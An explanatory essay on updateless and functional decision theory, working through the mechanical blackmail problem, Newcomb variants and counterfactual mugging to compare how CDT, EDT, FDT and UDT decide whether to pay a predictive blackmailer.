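# Updateless decision theory and the refusal of blackmail

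## What is the blackmail problem, and why do the standard theories pay?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choices will bring about. The two standard theories are causal decision theory (CDT), which recommends the act with the best expected effects, and evidential decision theory (EDT), which recommends the act that would be the best news. Both take into account everything the agent has observed. Updateless decision theory (UDT), a family of theories that grew out of Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), recommends the responses to observations that have the highest expected value under the prior, the probabilities the agent held before she made the observation. Functional decision theory (FDT), the subject of Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), treats a choice as the output of the agent's decision function.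 It recommends the output with the best expected results, counting its effects wherever that function runs or someone predicts it.

These theories recommend the same action in most everyday choices, but they differ when a blackmailer can predict her victim's response. In the standard case, CDT and EDT recommend paying, while UDT and FDT recommend refusing, even after the victim has received the threat.

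### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares call the standard case mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has written a computer program that will publish it on the internet, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, only the victim can stop it, by wiring the blackmailer $1,000 within 24 hours. Starting the program also sends the victim a letter explaining the situation. The blackmailer wants the $1,000 but does not want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay on receiving the letter, and she predicts this victim perfectly. The victim receives the letter and must decide whether to pay.

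| What happens | Victim | Blackmailer |
|---|---|---|
| The program never runs | $0 | $0 |
| The program runs and the victim pays | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| The program runs and the victim refuses | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

In the bottom row, the threat hurts the threatener as much as the victim, which is common in real threats. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, observed that threats tend to be harmful to the threatener or even irrational to carry out, so the threatener has to make them plausible. Armstrong (2010), in *The Blackmail Equation*, described a model of Yudkowsky's in which the threatener solves this problem by committing himself. A baron threatens to reveal his own affair with a countess. Each would lose 100 units of utility if the affair were exposed, and hush money would move 10 units from her to him. If the baron can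 bind himself to talk unless she pays, and the countess treats that as a fixed fact, she compares a loss of 10 with a loss of 100 and pays. He then never has to carry out the threat, so the harm it would have done him hardly matters.

In mechanical blackmail, the program makes the baron's commitment for him. The threat is credible because the blackmailer can no longer change the outcome by the time the victim reads about it. She therefore has to be cautious when she decides whether to start the program, and that decision depends on her prediction of whether the victim will pay. Suppose she is not a perfect predictor and gives probability q to payment. She gains on average only if 1,000 × q is more than 1,000,000 × (1 − q), which requires q to be above roughly 99.9%, so a victim who seems even slightly likely to refuse is a bad target.

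The encounter also happens only once. If the victim expected more blackmailers next year, she might refuse this one to deter the others, and any theory that judges acts by their consequences could approve. Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, rules this out in his critical essay *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his version the victim is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing is useless as a signal. He also makes the blackmailer an extremely reliable but not infallible predictor, so even a committed refuser may receive a letter. Both stipulations are worth keeping, the second because a refuser would never receive a letter from a perfect predictor, which makes it hard to say what her choice on receiving one would mean.

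### Some terms

A handful of technical terms come up constantly in this debate, and the example is enough to explain them.

*Utility* is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares use dollars for it. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A 1% risk of the million-dollar exposure therefore counts as a loss of $10,000.

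The victim's *prior* is the set of probabilities she had before any letter came. She gave some probability to a world in which the program runs and some to a quiet world in which it does not. *Updating* means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what she has observed. Once she has read the letter and updated, the quiet world has probability zero.

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), is a way to work out what would happen if X were x. The agent sets X to x directly in her model of the world and recomputes only what depends on X. A blackmail victim who intervenes on her own act sets it to "refuse" and works out what she would then lose, with the letter's arrival held fixed.

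A *policy* assigns an act to every possible observation. An example is "if a letter comes, refuse; if no letter comes, carry on as usual". *Precommitment* means binding oneself to an act in advance. The victim could have precommitted a month ago by irrevocably instructing her bank to block any transfer to the blackmailer.

### The two calculations

CDT and EDT are both expected utility theories, and Yudkowsky and Soares give a single formula for both. An act's expected utility is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the outcome's utility times the probability that it would come about if the agent, having observed x, performed the act. The two theories disagree about how to interpret the "if".

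Their illustration of the dispute is an agent who may pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Given the news that she took the $1, one should suspect that she had a reason. Perhaps a strange man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But had she taken the $1 instead of the $100, with everything else as it is, she would just be $99 poorer. EDT reads the "if" in the way that brings in the strange man, as a matter of what the act is evidence for. CDT reads it as a question about what the act would cause. In symbols, with V for the utility of the outcome, ACT for what the agent does and OBS for what she has observed, a CDT agent picks the act a with the highest value of

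E[V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x]

and an EDT agent picks the act with the highest value of

E[V | ACT = a, OBS = x].

The only difference is the "do". The observation x sits behind the bar in both.

In the blackmail case, x is the arrival of the letter. The CDT agent first intervenes to set her act to "pay". The program stops and she loses $1,000. She then sets her act to "refuse". Her model holds the letter and the prediction behind it fixed, because they are in the past and her act can't affect them. The program runs its course and she loses $1,000,000. She pays because $1,000 is the smaller loss. If she believes that the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, the second scenario is odd, because in it a perfect predictor got it wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as the root of what is wrong with CDT, but the CDT agent can still do the calculation.

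The EDT agent conditions on her act instead of intervening on it. Given that the letter has come, she loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. Paying is much better news, so she pays too.

If the predictor is perfect, a letter followed by a refusal has probability zero, so the expected utility conditional on it is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT ignores acts that have probability zero, which leaves payment as the only candidate, and the agent pays without comparing it to anything. The comparison becomes possible if the blackmailer is fallible. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from one refuser in a thousand, and the victim is not quite certain whether she herself will pay. Both conditional expectations now exist, and they are the same −$1,000 and −$1,000,000 as before. The error rate doesn't change them because it affects only how likely a refuser is to get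 a letter, and this victim, having updated, no longer treats that as an open question.

(The rule about probability zero also works in the other direction. An EDT agent who was already certain that she would refuse could not so much as consider paying. So the verdict that EDT pays depends on her giving payment at least some probability.)

The EDT agent pays the blackmailer even though EDT usually does well against predictors. In Newcomb's problem, the best-known example, an agent may take either a closed box alone or the closed box and a visible $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The CDT agent takes both, because the contents are already settled and taking both adds $1,000 either way. The EDT agent takes only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that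 it contains the $1,000,000. Her expected winnings are $990,000 if she takes it alone and $11,000 if she takes both.

In the blackmail case, unlike the original Newcomb's problem, the EDT agent already knows the prediction, because she has received the letter. Her choice therefore can't be good or bad news about it. Yudkowsky and Soares get the same result by making Newcomb's box transparent. An EDT agent who can see the million also takes the extra $1,000, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000 and she can learn nothing more about the prediction from her choice. So the usual disagreement between the two standard theories has no bearing on this sort of blackmail. Both theories recommend paying because both evaluate the act after updating on the letter.

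### What the payer loses

The comparison leaves out that the blackmailer can make it too. She sees that a CDT or EDT agent will pay, concludes that the threat is safe to make, and makes it. Agents who predictably refuse mostly don't receive letters. Against a perfect predictor who has her program ready, the payer loses $1,000 and the refuser loses nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares note that both CDT and EDT agents would pay for a way to bind themselves not to pay blackmailers. If a lawyer offers a CDT agent a contract that makes such payments impossible, and does so before the blackmailer makes her prediction, signing would causally affect the prediction, so the agent includes that effect in her calculation. Signing would prevent the blackmail letter, whereas without the contract the agent would receive the letter and knows she would pay. The contract is therefore worth up to $1,000 to her.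 An EDT agent arrives at the same figure by conditioning.

Now suppose the blackmailer is slightly fallible and a letter comes anyway. The agent who bought the contract faces a loss of $1,000,000 that $1,000 would have averted, and by her own reasoning she should offer the lawyer up to $999,000 to tear it up. Her goals haven't changed, and she hasn't found a mistake in her earlier reasoning, since she always knew such a letter was possible. She has only learned that it came. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *updateless decision theory* calls a theory "dynamically inconsistent" if an agent following it would endorse one act beforehand but perform another when the time comes.

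Philosophers knew about the pattern well before anyone proposed UDT, and many of them do not regard it as a defect. Schwarz treats it as standard lore that an agent would sometimes be better off irrational. In his example, Stormy has found out about an indiscretion of Donald's. If Donald refuses to pay and exposes her, both suffer, because his secret comes out and she is revealed as a blackmailer. It is therefore rational for him to pay, so it is in Stormy's interest to blackmail him. If he were irrational enough to expose her anyway, and she knew it, she would leave him alone. On this view Donald has reason to envy the irrational man, but that does not make refusing rational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory of rational choice misapplies the word "rational" if its followers reliably do worse than the people it calls irrational. The two sides agree about who receives letters and about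 what a victim with a letter loses by refusing, but they disagree about which of these facts should determine what she does.

### The earlier version with a trading agent

Yudkowsky and Soares took their case from a similar story called counterfactual blackmail in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). The victim is an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher, known for her honesty and for predicting how such systems behave, gets hold of its source code. She has built a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the agent can prevent its activation only by wiring her $100 million in that time. She will release it only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay.

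Once the virus is out, the agent loses $100 million by paying and $150 million or more by refusing, so CDT recommends paying. The researcher can see this from the agent's code and therefore releases the virus.

The trading agent saves a third of its possible loss by giving in, while the victim of mechanical blackmail, the later case, saves 99.9% of hers. The later case is therefore a much harder test of the recommendation to refuse. By the same arithmetic as before, a researcher who cared only about average winnings would release the virus if the chance of payment were above 60%, and an agent that was merely likely to refuse would not be safe from her. Soares and Fallenstein stipulate that the researcher is very risk-averse, and this assumption matters more here than in mechanical blackmail.

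The source code still helps explain the prediction, because the researcher only has to work out what a program she has in front of her will do. It also means the agent has a designer, and Soares and Fallenstein put the puzzle in terms of the designer's choice. Someone who followed CDT while building a trading agent that might later face this researcher would build one that refuses to pay, even though an agent that itself runs on CDT pays once the virus is out.

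## How does an agent holding the letter conclude that it should refuse?

A CDT agent holds the letter fixed when she asks what would happen if she acted differently. An FDT agent asks what would happen if her decision function had a different output. The blackmailer decided whether to send the letter by predicting that output, so she can't vary the output while holding the letter fixed. Otherwise, she calculates expected utility in the usual way.

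### The rule

Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule as

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

The symbols a, V and x mean the same as in the formulas for CDT and EDT, so x is again the arrival of the letter. "Argmax over a" is the act that makes the expression after it largest. P is the agent's prior, and G is a graph of her model of the world, with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the second depends on the first.

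Unlike a CDT agent's model, this one includes variables for the outputs of mathematical functions. One of them might be the value of 6288 + 1048, and a sensible agent puts nearly all of her probability on 7336. Another is the output of the agent's own decision function on input x, which is the variable inside the "do". The same symbols on the left of the equation stand for the act she ends up choosing, and Yudkowsky and Soares underline the letters inside the "do" to distinguish the two. The rule isn't circular, because her model needs to include the variable but she doesn't need to know its value, which she is still working out.

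The "do" means the same thing as it did for CDT. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the model as a list of equations, each computing one variable from the ones it depends on. Intervening on a variable means deleting its equation and substituting the chosen value for the variable in the other equations.

A CDT agent deletes the equation for her act, while an FDT agent overrides the output of her decision function, which is upstream of both her act and any good prediction of it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) summarizes this as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

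The arrow from the function to the prediction represents subjunctive dependence, not physical causation. Two physical systems are subjunctively dependent when they compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and her predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if 6288 + 1048 had a different sum, both would display it.

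Such an arrow can exist even if the blackmailer has no replica of the victim in her head. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death may look people up in an appointment book, and if the book is reliable about where they will go, its entries still depend on how they decide. But a good track record isn't enough. Levinstein and Soares also describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye color. A blue-eyed FDT agent takes both boxes, because the prediction would be the same whatever her function's output was.

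The graph is the weakest part of the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there is no general method for inferring subjunctive dependence from observation, as there is for causation, and supposing that a function has an output it doesn't have means supposing something mathematically impossible. They assume that the agent already has an accurate graph. This assumption is fairly mild in mechanical blackmail, because the story specifies what the blackmailer's decision depends on.

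### From the letter to the refusal

The model has four equations below the agent's decision function when written in Sjölander's style. The probability that the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer is e.

- **Prediction.** If the function's output on "letter" is "pay", the blackmailer predicts payment. If the output is "refuse", she predicts refusal, except that with probability e she wrongly predicts payment.
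- **Letter.** The program runs, and the letter arrives, if she predicts payment.
- **Act.** If the letter arrives, the victim does whatever her function outputs on "letter". If it doesn't, she does whatever her function outputs on "no letter".
- **Utility.** The victim loses $1,000 if the program runs and she pays, $1,000,000 if it runs and she refuses, and nothing if it never runs.

The third equation is unusual because, in Yudkowsky and Soares's graph for this case, the blackmailer's decision determines which of two outputs controls the victim's body. The output on "letter" might never control the body, but it would still have affected the outcome through the first equation.

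When the letter arrives, the agent sets the variable "my function's output on 'letter'" to "pay" and works down the list to see what follows. The blackmailer predicts payment, the program runs, the letter comes, and she wires the money, losing $1,000.

The agent then sets the same variable to "refuse". In this case the blackmailer almost certainly predicts refusal and leaves the program alone, so no letter comes and the agent does whatever she outputs for "no letter". With probability e, the blackmailer predicts wrongly, the letter comes, and she refuses and loses $1,000,000. If e is small enough, refusing has the better expected result, so she refuses.

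A CDT agent could use the same four equations, but she would delete only the third. Deleting it leaves the prediction and the letter unchanged, so she pays.

Unlike an EDT agent, the FDT agent can evaluate paying even if she is already certain that she will refuse, because she can set a variable to any value by hand, however improbable that value was.

### The break-even error rate

If payers always get a letter, the two expected utilities are

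E[V | do(output on "letter" = pay)] = −$1,000

E[V | do(output on "letter" = refuse)] = −e × $1,000,000

and they are equal when e is 0.1%, or one mistaken threat for every thousand refusers.

| Chance that a refuser gets a letter (e) | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from refusing | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 | Refusing |
| 0.011% | $1,000 | $110 | Refusing |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 | Refusing |
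| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | Either |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 | Paying |
| 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 | Paying |

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a 0.09% chance of error, at which the agent refuses and expects to lose $900. They then write that she pays if the chance of error is 0.011%. By their own rule, she has even more reason to refuse at that rate, since refusing costs her only $110 on average. The 0.011% looks like a misprint for 0.11%.

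The last row of the table matters more than the misprint. The predictor in their version of Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time. Even a blackmailer who was that accurate about refusers would get her $1,000 from an FDT agent, and she could get as much as $10,000 if she asked for it. So FDT recommends refusing the blackmailer in this problem because she is so accurate, not because it rules out paying blackmailers in general.

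The threshold of 0.1% is the demand divided by the threatened damage. In Soares and Fallenstein's earlier story, the demand is at most two-thirds of the damage, so the trading agent does better by refusing as long as the researcher mistakes refusers for payers less than two-thirds of the time. If payers don't always get a letter, refusing is better when refusers get letters less than a thousandth as often as payers do. How common blackmailers are makes no difference, because it scales both expected losses equally.

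### What the agent does with the letter

It can look as though the agent has simply ignored what she saw. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she responds to the letter by changing which variable she intervenes on. If no letter had come, she would have been setting her function's output on "no letter" and thinking about an ordinary day. (In the version they prefer, she chooses a whole policy covering both inputs, but they say that this makes no difference in any of the cases they discuss.)

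So the letter determines which output the FDT agent is choosing, but it doesn't remove any worlds from her calculation. A CDT or EDT agent who reads the letter rules out the quiet world, where no letter arrives. The FDT agent instead uses the probability her model gives that world after she sets her output, which is zero if she sets it to "pay" and nearly one if she sets it to "refuse".

In everyday decisions, this procedure usually gives the same answer as updating. If the agent sees rain and wonders whether to take an umbrella, she calculates one total with her output on "rain" set to "take it" and another with it set to "leave it". That output has no effect in dry worlds, so they add the same amount to both totals, and only the rainy worlds affect the comparison. She therefore chooses as she would if she had updated on the rain. The two procedures give different answers in the blackmail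 case because the agent's output on "letter" affects how likely she is to receive the letter.

A fallible blackmailer makes it easier to see what information the agent is leaving out. Suppose the agent is sure that she is a refuser, and a letter comes anyway. She can infer that the blackmailer has made a rare mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and say that she refuses even though she knows the prediction was wrong. But if the equations hold the mistake fixed, the program is running, and she loses $1,000,000 with her output set to "refuse" and $1,000 with it set to "pay". An agent who updated on the mistake before intervening on her decision function would therefore pay, as a CDT agent does.

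The $900 is an average over the 99.91% of cases in which the blackmailer is right about a refuser and the 0.09% in which the blackmailer is wrong, and this agent knows which kind of case she is in. So subjunctive dependence alone isn't enough to make her refuse. She must also keep using the average after learning that her own case is one of the bad ones, and FDT's critics mainly dispute whether that can be rational.

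By her own reasoning, at least, the agent doesn't regret refusing. Unlike the CDT agent who had signed the lawyer's contract, she wouldn't want a way out. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if her decision function led her to pay once the letter came, the blackmailer would predict that too and send her more letters.

### The transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a case without a threat, the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which they credit to Drescher. Box A holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. She is again right 99% of the time. An agent following CDT or EDT takes both boxes.

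An FDT agent who sees the million selects the variable "my output on 'full'". She sets it to "take only box B". In 99% of cases the predictor gets this right and fills the box, and the agent collects $1,000,000. In the other 1% box B is empty, and a different output, the one on "empty", controls what she does. If q is the probability that she takes both boxes on seeing box B empty, those cases are worth $1,000 × q each. The total is

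0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q.

Then she sets her output on "full" to "take both". Now the predictor fills box B only by mistake, and the total is

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q.

An agent facing an empty box has no reason to leave the $1,000, so q should be 1. A policy of leaving the $1,000 when the million is there then gives $990,010, against $11,000 for a policy of taking it. The first policy is better for any value of q. So the agent leaves the $1,000, even though she can see that the million is there and that taking box A as well wouldn't make it vanish.

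The formula that Yudkowsky and Soares display for this case doesn't match their calculation. It reads

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, full) = a), OBS = full]

with the observation back behind the bar. If the agent really conditioned on seeing a full box, she would drop every case in which the box was empty and take both boxes, as an EDT agent does. Their calculation includes the empty-box cases, and their general rule has no OBS term in it, so the extra term is probably a slip. But it would be an expensive one to copy, because with the term the rule recommends two boxes and without it one.

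One-boxing in Newcomb's problem requires a far less accurate predictor than refusing blackmail does. With these prizes, taking one box is better on average as soon as the predictor is right slightly more than half the time. The sums are the same as in mechanical blackmail, but a one-boxer gives up $1,000 for a better chance of $1,000,000, while an agent who refuses blackmail risks $1,000,000 to avoid losing $1,000. Someone who is persuaded to one-box at 99% accuracy therefore doesn't yet have a reason to refuse an equally accurate blackmailer.

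### A letter that a refuser never receives

When the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, e is zero and the arithmetic is trivial, but it is harder to say who is doing it. A perfect predictor never sends a letter to an agent who would refuse, so an agent who starts from "a letter has come" and concludes "I refuse" is reasoning from a situation that her conclusion makes impossible.

The formula still gives an answer because it never conditions on the letter, so it never divides by a probability of zero. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT, like FDT, requires agents to imagine impossible situations. A CDT agent facing a perfect predictor imagines proving the predictor wrong, while an FDT agent imagines having seen something other than what she saw. Yudkowsky and Soares treat these imagined situations as tools for choosing, and they prefer FDT's because the agents who use them end up richer.

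This account of the blackmail case is conditional. If the agent received the letter, she would reason her way to refusing, and that is why she never receives it. This makes good sense as a description of her disposition, which is all the blackmailer responds to, but it is less helpful to an agent who believes she has the letter in front of her and wants to know what to conclude from it.

One suggestion is that the agent may be part of the blackmailer's prediction rather than the actual victim. To predict the victim, the blackmailer has to work out what the victim would do on seeing the letter. If the blackmailer does this in enough detail, her model will contain reasoning that begins with a letter arriving. Soares and Fallenstein describe their trading agent as acting, in a sense, as if it can't tell whether it is seeing the virus or is merely the blackmailer's prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares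 suggest something close to this in the transparent boxes problem, where their agent reflects that the predictor is predicting her current line of thought and that her body is only "maybe" carrying it out. On this reading, nothing impossible has to happen. The letter appears in the model, the modelled victim refuses, and the blackmailer never starts the program.

Other writers have taken the idea literally and used it to defend CDT. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation would be conscious and couldn't tell itself from the original. Neal says CDT itself recommends taking one box in that situation. He thinks it is rational to take both boxes with the less accurate predictors that could exist today, which would rely on statistical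 patterns.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the calculation for the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that she is the predictor's simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the $1,000,000. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs her $1,000. Her expected gain from taking one box is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

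The same treatment can lead the victim of mechanical blackmail to pay. Suppose the blackmailer runs one perfect simulation of the victim reading the letter, and the victim follows CDT but knows that she might be the simulation. If she expects to pay, she should think that there are two readers of the letter, one simulated and one real, and give herself a 50% chance of being either. Refusing would save the real victim $1,000 if she is the simulation, but would cost her an extra $999,000 if she is real. On average refusing is worse by $499,000, so she pays.

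But if she expects to refuse, she can be sure that she is the simulation, because a real refuser would never have got a letter. Refusing then costs nothing, while paying would start a program that she expects the real victim to refuse to stop, at a cost of $1,000,000. So she refuses. Either expectation leads her to act as she expected, and CDT doesn't specify which one she should start with.

This agrees with a general result that Cooper and colleagues prove. Under certain conditions, a CDT agent with such doubts can settle on the policy that would have been best to choose in advance, though she may also be able to settle on others. They also explain how the approach differs from FDT. An agent who is either the simulation or the real thing influences either the prediction or the physical act, but not both. An FDT agent treats her choice as settling both, so she never considers refusing in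 a world where the simulation has already paid. Considering that case is what led the CDT agent to pay, and without it the FDT agent can only conclude that she should refuse.

An FDT agent's reason for refusing therefore can't be that she might be the model. That possibility helps explain how anyone could reason from a letter that never arrives, and Soares and Fallenstein offer it only as an "as if". A blackmailer might not simulate victims at all, and might instead use a reliable list of who would pay, like Death's appointment book. A victim who got a letter from this blackmailer could be certain that she was real and that the list was wrong about her. FDT would still recommend that she refuse if the list depended on her decision function and was wrong about fewer than one refuser in a thousand.

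## How does not updating differ from choosing a policy?

An agent who refuses to pay after receiving a blackmail letter departs from CDT in two ways. She evaluates a rule for responding to letters rather than a single payment, and she uses the probabilities she had before the letter came. Writers often describe these two departures as one. In *Updateless decision theories*, a short definition from 2016, Yudkowsky says that such theories maximize over policies "instead of using their sense inputs to update their beliefs", as if an agent had to do one or the other. Soares and Fallenstein call their version "policy selection", a name that describes only the first departure. But an agent can choose a policy after updating, or decline to update while choosing a single act, and in either case she pays a blackmailer who sometimes makes mistakes.

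A precommitment, such as the victim's instruction to her bank, involves both choosing a policy and not updating, which may be why the two are easy to confuse. The instruction is a policy because it covers any letter that might come, and she evaluates it while she still thinks that a letter might never arrive. LessWrong's entry on UDT says that the agent should behave as if she had made every commitment she would have liked to make, without having to think of them all beforehand. To do that, she has to choose a policy and evaluate it without updating on the letter.

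### A graph with a place for the rule

A causal graph of mechanical blackmail has to show why the prediction matches the act, even though the act comes later and can't have caused the prediction. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) does this by giving every ordinary variable a partner, called its mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to whatever has an arrow into it. The letter's mechanism is the blackmailer's practice of starting her program when she expects payment. The act's mechanism is the victim's decision rule, such as "pay if a letter comes" or "refuse if a letter comes". An agent's policy is the collection of her decision rules, one for each decision. The paper considers only problems with one decision, so it uses "rule" and "policy" more or less interchangeably.

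The most important arrow runs from the victim's decision rule to the mechanism of the prediction. The rule therefore affects both how likely she is to get a letter and what she does with one, just as the output of FDT's decision function does, while her act affects only what happens after the letter arrives. MacDermott and colleagues draw this graph for the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Mechanical blackmail has the same structure, with the letter in place of the full box.

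They have a further reason for attaching the prediction to the rule. Suppose a contrary victim would wire the money only if she had *not* received a letter. A blackmailer who tries to send letters to exactly those people who will in fact pay can't be right about her, because sending her a letter stops her from paying and not sending one leads her to pay. This makes the graph circular, since the act determines the prediction, the prediction determines the letter, and the letter determines the act. The circle disappears if the blackmailer predicts what she would do *on receiving a letter*, which is a fact about her rule. The prediction is then "refuse", the program stays off, and the prediction remains correct even though she sends the money unprompted. MacDermott and colleagues make the same argument about someone who takes one box only when the million is missing. They mention that Meacham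 had earlier dealt with such problems by forbidding agents to follow rules like this.

### Four ways to decide

An agent can choose an act or a rule, with or without updating. To compare the four combinations, suppose the blackmailer always sends payers a letter and mistakenly sends refusers one 0.05% of the time.

The CDT agent chooses an act after updating, and she pays, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000.

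Now suppose that she chooses an act but keeps her prior. She might be standing over her unopened mail, after the blackmailer has already made her decision, and have to tell the bank whether to send the money if the program is running. CDT's formula loses its observation term and becomes

E[V | do(ACT = a)].

If she thinks there is a 10% chance of a letter, paying costs her $100 on average and refusing costs her $100,000, so she still pays. She evaluates each act by intervening on it directly, which removes its connection to her rule, so the chance of a letter is 10% whichever act she considers. Her calculation now includes the possibility that no letter comes, but this contributes equally to both options and can't affect which is better. Similarly, a CDT agent in the original Newcomb's problem takes both boxes even though the box is closed and she has no observation of its contents to update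 on.

An agent could instead choose a rule but update on the letter, using

E[V | do(RULE = r), OBS = letter].

Setting the rule to "refuse" does change the prediction. Before she takes the letter into account, this rule gives her a 99.95% chance of being left alone and a 0.05% chance of exposure. But then she conditions on the letter, which eliminates the possibility of being left alone, so refusing means a certain loss of $1,000,000. The rule "pay" costs her $1,000, so she pays, even if she can see that refusing would have been the better rule.

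If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, the expected loss from refusing is undefined, as it was for the EDT agent. An agent who ignores options with undefined expected losses therefore pays by default.

The remaining combination is to choose a rule without updating, using

E[V | do(RULE = r)].

The rule "pay" costs $1,000. The rule "refuse" costs 0.05% of $1,000,000, or $500, and the agent refuses.

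| What she chooses | Probabilities she uses | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Updated | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pays |
| Act | Prior (10% chance of a letter) | $100 | $100,000 | Pays |
| Rule | Updated | $1,000 | $1,000,000 (undefined if the predictor is perfect) | Pays |
| Rule | Prior | $1,000 | $500 | Refuses |

MacDermott and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the transparent boxes. They say that acting as one would have precommitted to act requires both choosing a policy and not conditioning on the observation. They prefer "updatelessness" to "policy-selection" because choosing a policy while conditioning on what one has seen doesn't have the desired effect. They also say it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which an updating agent would choose differently if she chose policies instead of acts. The first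 and third rows of the table are consistent with this, except when the blackmailer is a perfect predictor.

MacDermott and colleagues also separate updating from how an agent works out what would follow from her choice. She can condition on it, as in EDT, intervene on it in a causal graph, as in CDT, or intervene on it in a graph that includes logical dependence, as in FDT. Each method has an updateful and an updateless version, which makes six theories. In the transparent boxes problem, agents who follow any of the three updateful theories take both boxes, while those who follow the updateless ones leave the $1,000 behind. MacDermott and colleagues believe no one had described the updateful version of FDT before. An agent who followed it would pay the blackmailer, even though she accepts subjunctive dependence.

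### Two complications

Both changes are necessary for agents who intervene on their choices, as in the table, but an agent who conditions on her act may need only one. She could leave the letter out of her calculation and ask whether "I send money" or "I send no money" would be better news. In this example, payers always get a letter and always send money, so from the news that she sent none, she would learn that she is a refuser. Refusers lose $500 on average and payers lose $1,000, so she refuses without choosing a rule. This works because her act is evidence about her rule, and the rule affects the prediction.

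However, this result depends on how she describes her options. If she describes the second option as "I defy the blackmailer", taking it implies that a letter came, since there must be a letter to defy. Her expected loss is again $1,000,000, and she pays. An agent who evaluates rules avoids this problem because she can adopt "refuse if a letter comes" whether or not one does.

Game theorists often represent a game as a table in which each player picks a complete strategy once, at the start. MacDermott and colleagues note that updatelessness can't matter in such a table, since the players have no observations to update on. In the blackmail case, the victim would pick "pay if threatened" or "refuse if threatened", and the blackmailer would pick "run the program" or "leave it off".

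The table has two *Nash equilibria*, meaning pairs of strategies where neither player would gain by changing only her own. In one, the victim would pay and the blackmailer runs the program. In the other, the victim would refuse and the blackmailer leaves it off. Standard game theory rejects the second because it also requires subgame perfection, meaning that each strategy must still be best at every later point in the game, including points the players never reach. A victim who had received the threat would do better by paying, so refusal fails this test. LessWrong's entry describes UDT as partly an attempt to get rid of this requirement. Its example is Alice, who threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, carrying out the threat would only leave her worse off, but he wouldn't have stolen from someone he expected to carry it out. Under UDT, it is rational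 for her to follow through if people rarely steal from those who do.

In one respect, the dispute over whether to update is older than UDT, because subgame perfection requires the victim to evaluate her strategy again from the point where the letter has arrived.

### The theory of 2009

In mechanical blackmail, only the agent's response to the letter matters, so it makes no difference whether she chooses that response or a whole policy. It can make a difference when she might receive any of several observations. Wei Dai's first version of UDT chose one response at a time, and he later changed it because of a case of this second kind.

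*Timeline of decision theory* dates that first version to 13 August 2009 and notes that the post presenting it, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory". Wei Dai describes an algorithm S that receives an input X containing all of S's memories and sensory data. S has a list of programs that might describe the world. It finds where those programs run S on input X, works out what would happen with each possible output, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. It doesn't set the probability of any program to zero when X arrives.

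Wei Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced in March of the same year. An agent has $100, and a reliable predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, he asks her for the $100. On tails, he gives her $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and he asks for the money. S evaluates only its output on the input "heads". If that output is "give", the agent ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If it is "keep", she has $100 either way. Giving has the higher average, so she hands over the money.

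In this example, the agent chooses a single entry in her policy without updating. Her calculation still includes the tails world, even though she can see that the coin landed heads.

Another of his examples shows how this procedure can reproduce ordinary learning. An urn starts with five red balls and five white ones. S states the probability that the next ball drawn will be red, and is scored on the accuracy of its probabilities. The outputs that score best on average, across every order in which the balls might come out, match those a person would give by updating. If the first ball is red, for example, the best answer for the second is four ninths.

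### The correction of 2010

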